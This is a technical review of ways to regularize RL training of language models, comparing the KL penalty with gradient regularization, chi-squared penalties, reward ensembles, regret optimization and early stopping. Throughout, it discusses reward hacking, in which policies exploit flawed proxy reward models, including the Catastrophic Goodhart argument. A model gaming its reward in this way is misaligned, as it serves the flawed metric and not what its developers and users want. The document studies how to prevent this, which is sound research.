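By this count, gradient regularization took 7 settings across the three model sizes, compared with 12 for the KL penalty and 9 for resets. But the table's list of candidates is incomplete. It omits γ = 0.03, which the paper elsewhere gives as the best value for the 1.5B model. The only value listed for the 3B model, 0.003, is also missing from the grids for the smaller models, so it probably came from other runs or from a guess.

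The grids also differ in spacing. The candidates for γ cover a hundredfold range in tenfold steps, while those for β cover a fivefold range, with each value about 1.5 times the last. Searching the whole range of γ as finely as that of β would take about a dozen values. The team could search a narrow range of β because earlier work had shown roughly where to look, and similar experience with γ might eventually narrow its range too.

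Ackermann and colleagues describe performance as "rather predictable" as γ changes, but say they had to tune γ for RLHF just as they had to tune β. Their tests on Reddit summaries with Pythia 1B show why:

| γ | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 48.7 |
| 0.001 | 58.4 |
| 0.003 | 55.5 |
| 0.01 | 47.6 |

A γ ten times too large lowered performance by almost 11 points. The best value on Reddit summaries was 0.001, compared with 0.03 for the 1.5B model on AlpacaFarm. This 30-fold difference is about as wide as the range of best β values for DPO in Gorbatovski and colleagues' searches. With one seed per value, the exact optimum on Reddit summaries is uncertain, but a single default γ seems unlikely to suit all learned reward models.

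The best of these win rates is also lower than the 62.2% the same paper reports for a tuned KL penalty with this model and task, and far below the 78.1% for resets. The scores may not be directly comparable, because the runs may have differed in length or other settings. Still, they are no evidence that gradient regularization would beat resets on summarization, and a developer with a similar task should try both.

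The mathematics experiments are better evidence that γ may need less tuning. The team took γ = 0.001 from its RLHF work as a conservative choice and used it unchanged on GSM8K and MATH, with two model sizes and two kinds of reward. Accuracy improved in every case. Someone training a similar model could reasonably start with this value and search for another only if the result is disappointing.

The comparison with the KL penalty is less informative, because the team did not tune β for these experiments either. They fixed it at 0.05, while some teams training with verifiable rewards use 0.001. The rewards differ in scale, so the two values are hard to compare, but a weaker penalty might well have narrowed the gap, particularly on the rule-based task, where training without a penalty beat β = 0.05. The team also tried a second learning rate for gradient regularization and for training without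 a penalty.

ε is a further setting, although it seems to need little attention. Karakida and colleagues found values around 0.05 best for their image models, while Ackermann and colleagues settled on 0.001 in early experiments and then kept it for every task and model.

### Tests by other teams

A developer re-implemented the method in early 2026 and described the work in two blog posts. *Dr. GRPO with Gradient Regularization* explains the plan to train on science questions, chosen because they often need an AI judge. *Using Gradient Regularization to Train Qwen-4B* reports that a 4B model trained with gradient regularization averaged 65.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, compared with 64.1% for plain GRPO and 64.3% for the untrained model. The lead is about two questions, which is within the variation between repeated trials. Since plain GRPO did not improve the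 model, the test had little chance of showing whether gradient regularization improves training. The project took about a week and a half and $800 of computing, much of it spent fixing problems unrelated to the method.

*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) reports a larger test. The three researchers added SAM to GRPO with verifiable rewards, hoping to keep the model's answers varied. Two of them also proved the result on continuous control that Ackermann and colleagues adapted. Pass@1 is the percentage of single attempts that succeed, and Pass@256 is the percentage of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. Each score is an average over three seeds.

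| Model and task | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, with SAM | Pass@256, GRPO | Pass@256, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, mathematics | 15.6 | 15.2 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, mathematics | 6.5 | 6.5 | 48.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, mathematics | 18.5 | 18.2 | 59.4 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, programming | 56.7 | 54.5 | 85.6 | 89.6 |

SAM led to a flatter region. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the weights of the 1.5B mathematics model, the loss rose by 0.06 on average with SAM and by 0.44 without it. The model trained with SAM also solved more problems when given many attempts, though several of the confidence intervals overlap. But its accuracy on a single attempt stayed the same or fell, whereas Ackermann and colleagues had found gains of 3 to 4 points over unregularized training in their rule-based mathematics experiments. Kim and colleagues applied SAM at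 only every tenth update and used a different reward, either of which could explain the difference. They used no KL penalty and did not measure reward hacking, so their results don't show whether gradient regularization can replace β when the reward is unreliable.

Their experience also suggests that the extra gradient is harder to use than the little computing time it adds would imply. A SAM step took only 0.43% longer than an ordinary one, but in a separate test, adding SAM without further changes cut Pass@1 on mathematics from 15.2% to 9.8%. In a smaller experiment on GSM8K, the training reward collapsed to zero unless the team gradually reduced the size of the shift.

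The final recipe reduces the shift over time, makes it smaller on batches with few correct answers, and subtracts the mean from each gradient. It has five settings: how often to apply SAM, the initial shift, the minimum shift, how strongly the shift responds to difficulty, and a lower limit on that response. With SAM applied every five updates instead of every ten, the model solved more problems when given many attempts, but its Pass@1 was noticeably lower, so a developer still has to choose how strongly to apply the method.

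## Other divergences and corrected rewards

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a value of β that works may not exist. When the reward has certain errors, a policy can earn unlimited proxy reward while staying almost identical to the reference model and giving no better answers. Some researchers have therefore replaced the KL divergence with another measure of distance, and others have tried to correct the reward itself.

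### When no β is large enough

The proof concerns heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as the errors get larger. Suppose that, for every t, the reference model has a 1/t³ chance of writing a response that the reward model overrates by at least t points. A policy could write such responses with probability 1/t and otherwise behave like the reference model. Its average reward would rise by about one point or more, because t × 1/t = 1. The table compares this with a light-tailed error, for which the reference model's chance of writing such a response is e⁻ᵗ.

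| Overrated by at least (t) | Policy's share of these responses | KL with a heavy tail (nats) | KL with a light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the KL required for the same gain shrinks towards zero. Larger gains also require little KL. At t = 10,000, writing the overrated responses ten times as often raises the reward by about 10 points with a KL of only 0.02 nats. True quality barely changes, because the policy almost always behaves like the reference model.

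The formula for the best policy also fails. It divides by Z, the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. Z is infinite because exp(t/β) eventually outgrows t³ for every β, so raising β doesn't help. Setting a KL target doesn't help either, because the KL divergence of these policies is already well below any reasonable target. Training might not find such a policy, though. Kwa and colleagues point out that it is only one of many kinds of policy that score well.

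### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. Most of the scores followed a roughly normal distribution, which has light tails, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

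They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best one scored only about two points above ordinary text, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 points. These results suggest that the heavy-tailed failure is not an immediate problem for models like these, but the team tested only two models and searched a tiny fraction of possible text.

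Light-tailed errors in the reward don't guarantee that lowering β will improve true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can raise quality without limit if the errors are also independent of quality and quality has no upper limit. In practice, however, over-optimized policies get worse, as in the summarization experiments by Stiennon and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality.

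For example, suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model errs only on responses within one standard deviation of the average, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 2. The very highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses, so selecting the top-scoring responses doesn't improve quality, even though the reward model is unbiased at every level of quality.

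Capping the reward is a simple remedy for heavy tails, but the developer has to choose the cap, and a cap can distort goals whose true value is heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to account for the size of very large gains or losses.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

The chi-squared divergence penalizes making rare text more likely much more heavily than the KL divergence does. The ratio z = π(y)/π₀(y) is the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. KL averages log z over the policy's responses, while chi-squared averages z − 1. When a response becomes a million times more likely, log z is 13.8 but z − 1 is about a million. In the heavy-tailed example above, the chi-squared divergence rises from about 10 at t = 10 to about 10,000 at t = 10,000.

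It also limits how unreliable the reward model can become. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average error on the policy's responses ≤ √(1 + χ²) × root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses

If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 and the chi-squared divergence is 99, the average error is at most 1. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) extends this bound to policies that are given different prompts from those used to train the reward model.

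Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, built the idea into DPO. (They are a different team from the one that reported the cost of 14B and 32B training runs.) DPO's loss compares log z for the two responses in a pair. Their method, χPO, compares z + log z and clips the result:

−log σ( clip( β · ( z(w) + log z(w) − z(l) − log z(l) ) ) )

The added z corresponds to a chi-squared penalty and log z to the usual KL penalty, both weighted by β. The log term is still needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can make a response's ideal probability exactly zero, which DPO's derivation does not allow.

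The change greatly reduces how much the ideal policy can raise the probability of any response. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a KL penalty lets a response become up to 22,026 times as likely as it was under the reference model, while χPO limits the increase to about 11 times. The lower limit helps when a high reward is a mistake, but it also suppresses good responses that the reference model rarely writes. If the reference model gives a correct answer a probability of 0.001, and that answer earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0, the ideal policy gives it a probability of 96% with KL and only 0.9% with χPO.

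Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for χPO. Suppose there are n preference pairs, and let C be 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of some policy the developer would like to match. Leaving out constants, χPO's true reward falls short of that policy's by at most

√(C/n) + β · C + 1/(β · n)

The bound depends on how well the data covers that one policy, whereas the corresponding bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy DPO could produce. The best β is proportional to 1/√(C · n), but C is unknown, and the team says it is unclear how to choose the best β from data. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n doesn't require knowing C, but the guarantee is slightly weaker. A developer with four times as much data would then halve β, but would still have to find the constant of proportionality.

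The paper illustrates the difference with a safe response that has probability 0.5 and reward 0.5, and two rare responses, only one of which is good. If the dataset contains neither rare response, the reward model may favour the bad one. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the ideal policy under DPO gives the bad response 96% of its probability, while χPO gives it 0.5%. Raising β to 0.1 lowers DPO's figure to 13%, so tuning helps here, but Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which no β works well for DPO.

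They tested both methods by training a 1B Pythia model on the Reddit summarization task. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and each win rate below is an average over three seeds.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

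At their best settings, χPO and DPO perform too similarly to tell apart, but χPO loses much less performance when β is too small. With one pass, cutting β tenfold lowered its win rate by 6 points, compared with 41 for DPO. This is direct evidence that χPO is less sensitive to β, but it covers only two values. The same β also gives a stronger penalty in χPO, which adds the chi-squared term to the KL term, so χPO might fail as badly at some smaller β. Neither method was tested above 0.05.

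### Penalizing changes in the states visited

A policy that acts over many steps can do great harm through small changes in each action. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward includes the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the original policy's actions, but the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

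They therefore penalize changes in the occupancy measure, which is the share of time a policy spends in each state and taking each action, with later steps counting for less. Their argument begins with a proxy reward that has a correlation of ρ with the true reward under the original policy. If σ is the proxy's standard deviation under that policy, the objective is

expected proxy reward − σ × √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²

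where χ² compares the two policies' occupancy measures. If a policy improves this objective over the original policy, its true reward must also be higher. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a policy exists.

A formula now sets the strength of the penalty, which scales automatically with the reward. The strength is 0.8σ at ρ = 0.6 and 0.44σ at ρ = 0.9. A developer could estimate ρ without any training runs by having people score a sample of the original policy's outputs. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a correlated proxy.

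In their experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of strengths for each penalty instead of relying on the formula. They ran five seeds per setting and reported the strength with the highest median true reward. The occupancy divergence can't be computed exactly, so they estimated it from the output of a second network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. Higher scores are better in the table.

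| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
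| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |

Occupancy penalties show the clearest gain on the glucose task, where they removed about a third of the shortfall and action penalties removed none. RLHF has no separate scores for occupancy penalties because the two kinds of penalty are equivalent there. A chatbot receives one prompt, writes one response and stops, so penalizing its responses already penalizes every state it visits. The difference could matter for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where the environment also responds.

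For ordinary RLHF, only the chi-squared divergence is new. It beat KL by 0.13 points at the best setting, which is less than the 0.27-point standard deviation of the KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues plot true reward against penalty strength and report that chi-squared and occupancy penalties seem to work over a wider range of strengths. This suggests that a coarser search might be enough, but a search is still necessary. For RLHF, they tried strengths down to 0.0001σ, which the formula would give only for a proxy almost perfectly correlated with the true reward.

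### Averaging or doubting several reward models

Another approach leaves the distance penalty alone and corrects the reward. Coste and colleagues proposed in 2023 to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a warning. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, implemented three ways of combining the scores:

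- the mean
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a coefficient times the variance

Suppose five models give one response scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give another response 2.5. The mean favours the first response, 3 to 2.5. The lowest score favours the second, 2.5 to 2. Subtracting the variance, with a coefficient of 1, from the mean also favours the second, 2.5 to −1. None of these rules can catch an error that all five models share.

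Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5B Qwen model against different rewards and scored it with a separate gold reward model. Gold reward improved by at most 0.94 with the mean of five reward models, 1.00 with the mean minus the variance, and 1.27 with GRPO and a single reward model. This is a poor test of ensembles because the five reward models were based on different and mostly small language models, while the single reward model was based on a larger one.

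Using the lowest score adds no coefficient to tune, but the variance rule does. Wang and colleagues set that coefficient to 1 and report no search over other values, so their results don't show whether it is easier to tune than β. A developer also has to train every reward model and score each response with all of them. Trying a new coefficient requires a new policy training run but no new reward models.

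### Preparing for the worst regret

Wang and colleagues call the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far the policy can follow a flawed reward but does not repair the reward. Their method assumes that the true rewards for a prompt's possible responses differ from the proxy's by a total of at most δ. The Wasserstein distance in the paper's title measures how far a distribution of possible rewards is from the proxy, but for this problem it reduces to that limit on the average rewards.

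Standard robust optimization chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward. Wang and colleagues minimize the worst-case regret, which is the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy for whichever rewards turn out to be true. For a single prompt, this regret equals

δ + max( r(y) − δ · π(y) ) − expected proxy reward

where the maximum is over all responses. It is largest when a response has a high proxy reward but the policy rarely writes it. The table gives the ideal policies for three responses with proxy rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.

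| Method | δ | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize proxy reward | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Best worst-case reward | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Best worst-case reward | 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 2 | 53% | 43% | 3% |

At δ = 2, the standard method does not use the proxy's ranking, while the regret method still does. Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks the responses correctly, the regret method's true reward is at least as high as the standard method's. Like β, δ has to grow in proportion to the scale of the reward.

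Because the possible responses are too many to list, the practical algorithm computes a bonus from 16 sampled responses per prompt and adds it to GRPO's reward. In the version that did best, δ equals a coefficient, α, times the policy's recent KL from the reference model. The KL therefore controls how much the algorithm allows for error in the reward, instead of acting as a penalty. A second setting, the temperature τ, controls how widely the bonus spreads across the samples.

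| Method | Peak gold improvement | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, with changing δ and shared bonus | 1.43 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Worst-case regret, with bonus for one response | 1.17 | 29.1 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33.3 |

These are averages over five seeds, using a proxy that agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of response pairs. With a proxy that agreed on 95.2%, the methods performed much more similarly. The method is therefore most useful when the reward model is informative but noticeably flawed.

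Wang and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero in every run, including those for PPO and GRPO, so their experiments show that the correction beats training with no KL penalty, but not that it beats a well-tuned one. They also searched 20 combinations of α and τ for the winning version and at least 15 settings for other versions, but describe only one setting each for PPO and GRPO. They tuned α and τ using a stronger reward model's scores on held-out prompts, so the method still needs a trusted judge.

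They chose α = 10, the largest value in the search, so the best value could be higher. They report that letting δ change with the KL was more stable than fixing it, and that sharing the bonus made training less sensitive to any one noisy response. But they don't list scores for different values of α, so it's unclear whether performance depends less on α than on β.

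## Removing the penalty and stopping early

Wang and colleagues set β = 0 for every method they compared, and many developers now routinely train that way. Without a penalty, the policy tends to move further from the reference model the longer it trains, so the developer controls the distance by choosing when to stop. If the checkpoints from a single run are as good as models trained with a penalty, that run can replace a sweep over β.

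### One run in place of a sweep

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI tested whether the penalty does anything that stopping early cannot. They used InstructGPT's 6B reward model as the gold reward, had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxy reward models on 90% of those labels. They then used PPO to train a 1.2B policy against a 1.2B proxy at several penalty strengths, tracking gold reward and KL divergence throughout.

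At any given KL distance from the reference model, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the reference model, but a run with a weaker penalty had the same gold reward when it passed that distance. Gao and colleagues therefore liken the penalty to early stopping, and they set β to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

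At the same KL, runs with a stronger penalty had a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. A developer who compared the runs by proxy reward would have wrongly concluded that the penalty helped.

According to the paper, this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. In replies to comments on leogao's forum post *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, the team said it was less confident in this finding than in the paper's others. The effect had recurred in other environments, but the team had also seen some evidence of settings that did not produce it. One commenter argued that the equivalence should fail for a very accurate proxy, because a policy that gets more proxy reward at the same KL should also get more gold reward.

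Other experiments also suggest that early stopping can't always replace the penalty. In the Reddit tests by Ackermann and colleagues, a decaying β gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL than a fixed one, so the penalty can change how much gold reward a policy reaches at a given KL. Lin, Lin and colleagues also found that training collapsed when β was too low, and early stopping can't help if the run never produced a good checkpoint.

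### Why a checkpoint can match a value of β

The idealized optimizer in the section on search costs helps explain the result. With β = 0, each update changes the log odds between two responses by the learning rate times the difference in their rewards. After T updates, the policy is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( learning rate × T × r(y) )

This is the ideal policy πᵦ for β = 1/(learning rate × T). In the earlier example of a question with one correct answer, stopping when learning rate × T reaches 1, 2 or 5 gives the correct answer a probability of 0.23, 0.45 or 0.94. Training to the optimum at β = 1, 0.5 or 0.2 gives the same probabilities.

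Real optimizers follow this path only roughly. Ordinary gradient ascent on the responses' logits changes each logit in proportion to the response's current probability. If two correct answers have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04, the first one's logit rises 1.5 times as fast, so the ratio between their probabilities grows, whereas πᵦ would preserve it. An unpenalized run can therefore lose variety that a model trained to its optimum at some β would keep.

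### How precisely to stop

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to gold reward during reinforcement learning. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants that depend on the reward model, the gain in gold reward over the starting policy is

d × (a − b · log d)

The gain peaks when log d = a/b − 1. At c times that d, the gain is c × (1 − log c) times its peak, whatever a and b are. In unpenalized runs, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so c is also roughly the number of steps divided by the number at the best stopping point.

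| Steps relative to the best stopping point | KL relative to the best | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 3 | 9 | −30% |

Stopping at half the ideal number of steps loses 15% of the gain, and stopping at double loses 39%. At triple, the policy is worse than before training. A handful of checkpoints should therefore be enough to get close to the peak, and when a developer is in doubt, the earlier one is the safer choice. These figures come from a formula fitted to one family of models, and the team says it probably fails very close to the starting point.

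The stopping point may transfer between policies better than β does. Gao and colleagues trained 1.2B and 6B policies against the same reward model, and gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. They tested only two policy sizes, but a developer could reasonably use the best KL for a small policy as a first guess for a larger one. The best KL does depend on the reward model. As reward models grew, b fell smoothly, which moves the peak to a higher KL.

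### Judging the checkpoints

Early stopping needs a trusted evaluation of each checkpoint, because the proxy reward usually keeps rising after quality begins to fall. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B chat model against an open 8B reward model. The reward rose from 51.3 at step 150 to 70.3 at step 450, but later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval than the one from step 150. The team called this reward hacking and reported the step-150 checkpoint, whose length-adjusted win rate was 80.9%, up from 59.4% before training. That score is probably a little optimistic because AlpacaEval also guided the choice of checkpoint, and a fresh set of prompts would give a fairer estimate.

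One training run can replace the five runs of a five-value sweep, but measuring ten checkpoints to within five percentage points takes about 3,840 comparisons, twice as many as judging the sweep's five models. A developer could reduce the number of comparisons by judging a few widely spaced checkpoints first and then only those near the best.

### Training only a small part of the model

Restricting which weights can change is another way to limit the policy without a KL penalty. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) trained a 7B LLaMA model with PPO using low-rank adapters (LoRA). They compared training without a penalty to training with each of several penalties, all at β = 0.02. A group of language models judged the answers to 805 instructions against those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.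 Each LoRA score is an average over three runs.

| Training | Penalty | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | none | 37.0 |
| PPO on all weights, public model | KL, negative terms set to zero | 46.7 |
| PPO with LoRA | KL, negative terms set to zero | 47.5 |
| PPO with LoRA | KL | 46.7 |
| PPO with LoRA | none | 48.2 |
| PPO with LoRA | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 49.8 |

Removing the penalty did no harm. A penalty based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both models with their average, did slightly better than no penalty. With 805 instructions, differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

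Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA acts as a regularizer. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but a rank-8 adapter changes it using only 65,536 trainable parameters. The team also adapted only the attention layers, which left most of the network unchanged. A policy this constrained may be unable to learn some of the strange outputs that a reward model overrates.

They could not test this explanation properly, because training all the weights needed eight A100 GPUs and they had two. Without a full fine-tuning run at β = 0, it is unclear whether the result came from LoRA, the short run of about 100 steps, or a reward model that was hard to exploit. Mukobi and colleagues also trained 7B LLaMA models with adapters, and their β sweep gave its worst result at β = 0, which is evidence against relying on LoRA alone.

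LoRA also has its own settings. In Sun and colleagues' set-up, lowering the scale of the adapters from 64 to 1 cut the win rate by about 6 points, far more than any change to the penalty did.

### Recipes with no penalty

Developers of reasoning models and agents have gone further than these experiments by dropping the penalty from their main training runs. According to Lambert's lecture, the team behind GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model, removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". The recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. Lambert also shows a run with β = 0 on OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Over about a million episodes, the reward from the automatic checker rose, while the KL rose and then fluctuated without growing out of control.

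*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe without a KL penalty for training models of 2B to 27B parameters to complete tasks in a computer terminal, where a program tests the result. Runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. Lambert, one of the paper's authors, reports that a small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so the team set β = 0 in the final recipe. He doesn't give the size of either effect, which makes it hard to judge whether another team should make the same choice.

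Ivison and colleagues stabilized training in other ways. They computed the model's final layer at higher numerical precision and sampled 32 attempts per task instead of 8. They also made the software that runs the tasks more reliable, which could allow training to run smoothly to 1,000 steps instead of collapsing at 300.

The recipe still includes a form of early stopping. Most runs lasted 500 steps. The team evaluated the model every 100 steps and kept the checkpoint that scored highest on Terminal-Bench Lite. For the 9B model, that score rose from 49.4% to 65.6%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which the team did not use to select the checkpoint, it rose from 20.5% to 29.6%.

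### Limiting drift from the sampling policy

Lambert argues that the main danger in agent training is now drift from the sampling policy, the version of the model that generated the responses, rather than drift from the starting model. Usually one program generates the responses and another computes the gradients, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. Many systems also generate responses while training continues, so the model may have been updated several times before the trainer uses them. In the Tmax experiments, instability grew when tasks took more than 10 turns and was absent below 5.

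PPO and GRPO already limit this drift by clipping. They divide a token's current probability by its probability when it was sampled, and once this ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, they typically ignore updates that would push it further out. Qi and colleagues argue that the ratio is a poor measure for language models, which choose among a huge number of tokens, most of them unlikely. Their method, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), uses the absolute change in probability instead. It ignores an update if the token's probability has already changed by more than a threshold δ and the update would push it further. The table shows both rules applied to two examples from the paper, with δ = 0.15.

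| Probability when sampled | Current probability | Ratio | Absolute change | Clipping | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | blocks | allows |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | allows | blocks |

Clipping stops the model from learning to use a rare token slightly more often, but allows a large drop in the probability of a token it was almost certain of. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) notes that the tokens clipping restrains too much are often exploratory.

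Qi and colleagues tested stability by training a 1.5B model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least sometimes. Methods with no limit on drift eventually collapsed, while DPPO came close to perfect scores on the training problems. The team then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent a collapse, and found it was enough to block updates that punished a wrong answer by cutting a token's probability by 0.5 or more. These made up at most 0.5% of updates. Blocking only cuts of 0.8 or more was too loose to prevent a collapse.

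That finding suggests why a small KL penalty had significant drawbacks as a remedy in Tmax. It penalizes distance from the reference model on every token throughout training, but the damage may come from a few large updates.

DPPO replaces the clipping range with δ, a limit on the change in probability. Qi and colleagues used 0.15 or 0.2 for most experiments, and 0.05 for a version that measures the change by KL divergence. Ivison and colleagues used 0.1. On a 30B model, values from 0.10 to 0.20 performed similarly, as did values from 0.05 to 0.15 for the KL version. These ranges are narrow, but δ has the advantage over β that its meaning stays the same if every reward is multiplied by 10, because it refers to a change in probability. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 use related rules with their own limits.

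None of these thresholds limits how far the policy can eventually move from its starting point. Each new batch has a new sampling policy, so a token's probability could rise by 0.1 per batch, from nearly 0 to nearly 1 in ten batches. DPPO therefore guards against unstable updates but not against a flawed reward. The chat model whose AlpacaEval score fell after step 150 was trained with DPPO.

### Why the policy may stay close anyway

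Reinforcement learning may need less of a penalty than its objective suggests, because the policy learns from its own responses. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 10% of the time. The always-correct policy closest to the reference model keeps those correct answers in their original proportions, at a KL of log(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats. Supervised fine-tuning could instead teach the model correct answers written by someone else, to which the reference model gave a total probability of 0.001. The fine-tuned model would score just as well but be 6.9 nats away. Reinforcement learning would rarely reinforce those answers, because the policy would rarely sample them.

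Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal call this tendency "RL's Razor" in a 2026 paper of that name. By Lambert's account, they found that reinforcement learning matched supervised fine-tuning on a new task with less drift and less forgetting of earlier abilities. The KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task's data and in the opposite direction from the usual penalty, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96. The advantage came entirely from training on the model's own samples, and penalizing wrong answers made no discernible difference.

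Lambert describes a navigation experiment that supports the same conclusion. Researchers trained models on absolute directions such as "north", then tested them on relative ones such as "left". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the relative directions from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%.

This is a reason to expect less drift than with supervised fine-tuning, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can drift. The unpenalized policy in the WARP experiments still drifted very far. The same tendency applies when the reward is wrong, so training then favours nearby ways of exploiting it.

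### When β = 0 costs diversity

Even with an automatic checker, removing the penalty can make a policy's answers too uniform to keep learning. Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, trained models to translate questions into database queries, using tools to inspect the database and test each query. On Gemma 4 E4B, a small model from Google, they compared β = 0 with this schedule:

- β = 0.005 for the first 40 steps
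- β = 0.001 for the next 40
- β = 0 from then on

Diversity was measured by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. At β = 0, entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy stalled. With the schedule, entropy fell only to 0.20 and the model was still improving after step 100.

The schedule's final accuracy was 2.09 points higher than that of training at β = 0, a difference of about 32 of the 1,534 test questions. The schedule raised the model's accuracy from 65.1% to 68.5%, so training at β = 0 would have gained only about 1.2 points. GRPO gets no training signal from a question when every attempt at it earns the same reward, so a policy whose answers lose variety early also loses much of its training signal.

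Kakkar and colleagues did not report a run at a constant β of 0.005 or 0.001, so the benefit may come from having any early penalty, not from the decay. They also used ordinary ratio clipping, with a slightly wider upper limit. DPPO might have preserved more variety at β = 0, but the Tmax results are not enough to tell, because they came from different tasks and models. A developer who copies the schedule has to choose two values of β and two switching points.

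Stopping early can preserve diversity without a penalty. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7B mathematics model for 20 passes over its training problems. After the fifth pass, accuracy on the training problems kept rising, from 69% to 77%, but accuracy on held-out problems levelled off at around 72%. On two harder benchmarks, the later passes had these effects:

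| Passes over the data | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved in 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.3 | 75.2 |
| 20 | 37.7 | 70.6 |

Stopping after five passes would have avoided three-quarters of the training and a 4.6-point drop in Pass@256, but Pass@1 would have been 0.4 points lower. A developer who monitored only Pass@1 would have missed the drop. Chen and colleagues explain it by noting that a problem solved once in eight attempts is already almost certain to be solved in 256. Further training on that problem can't raise Pass@256 but still concentrates probability on a few favoured solutions.

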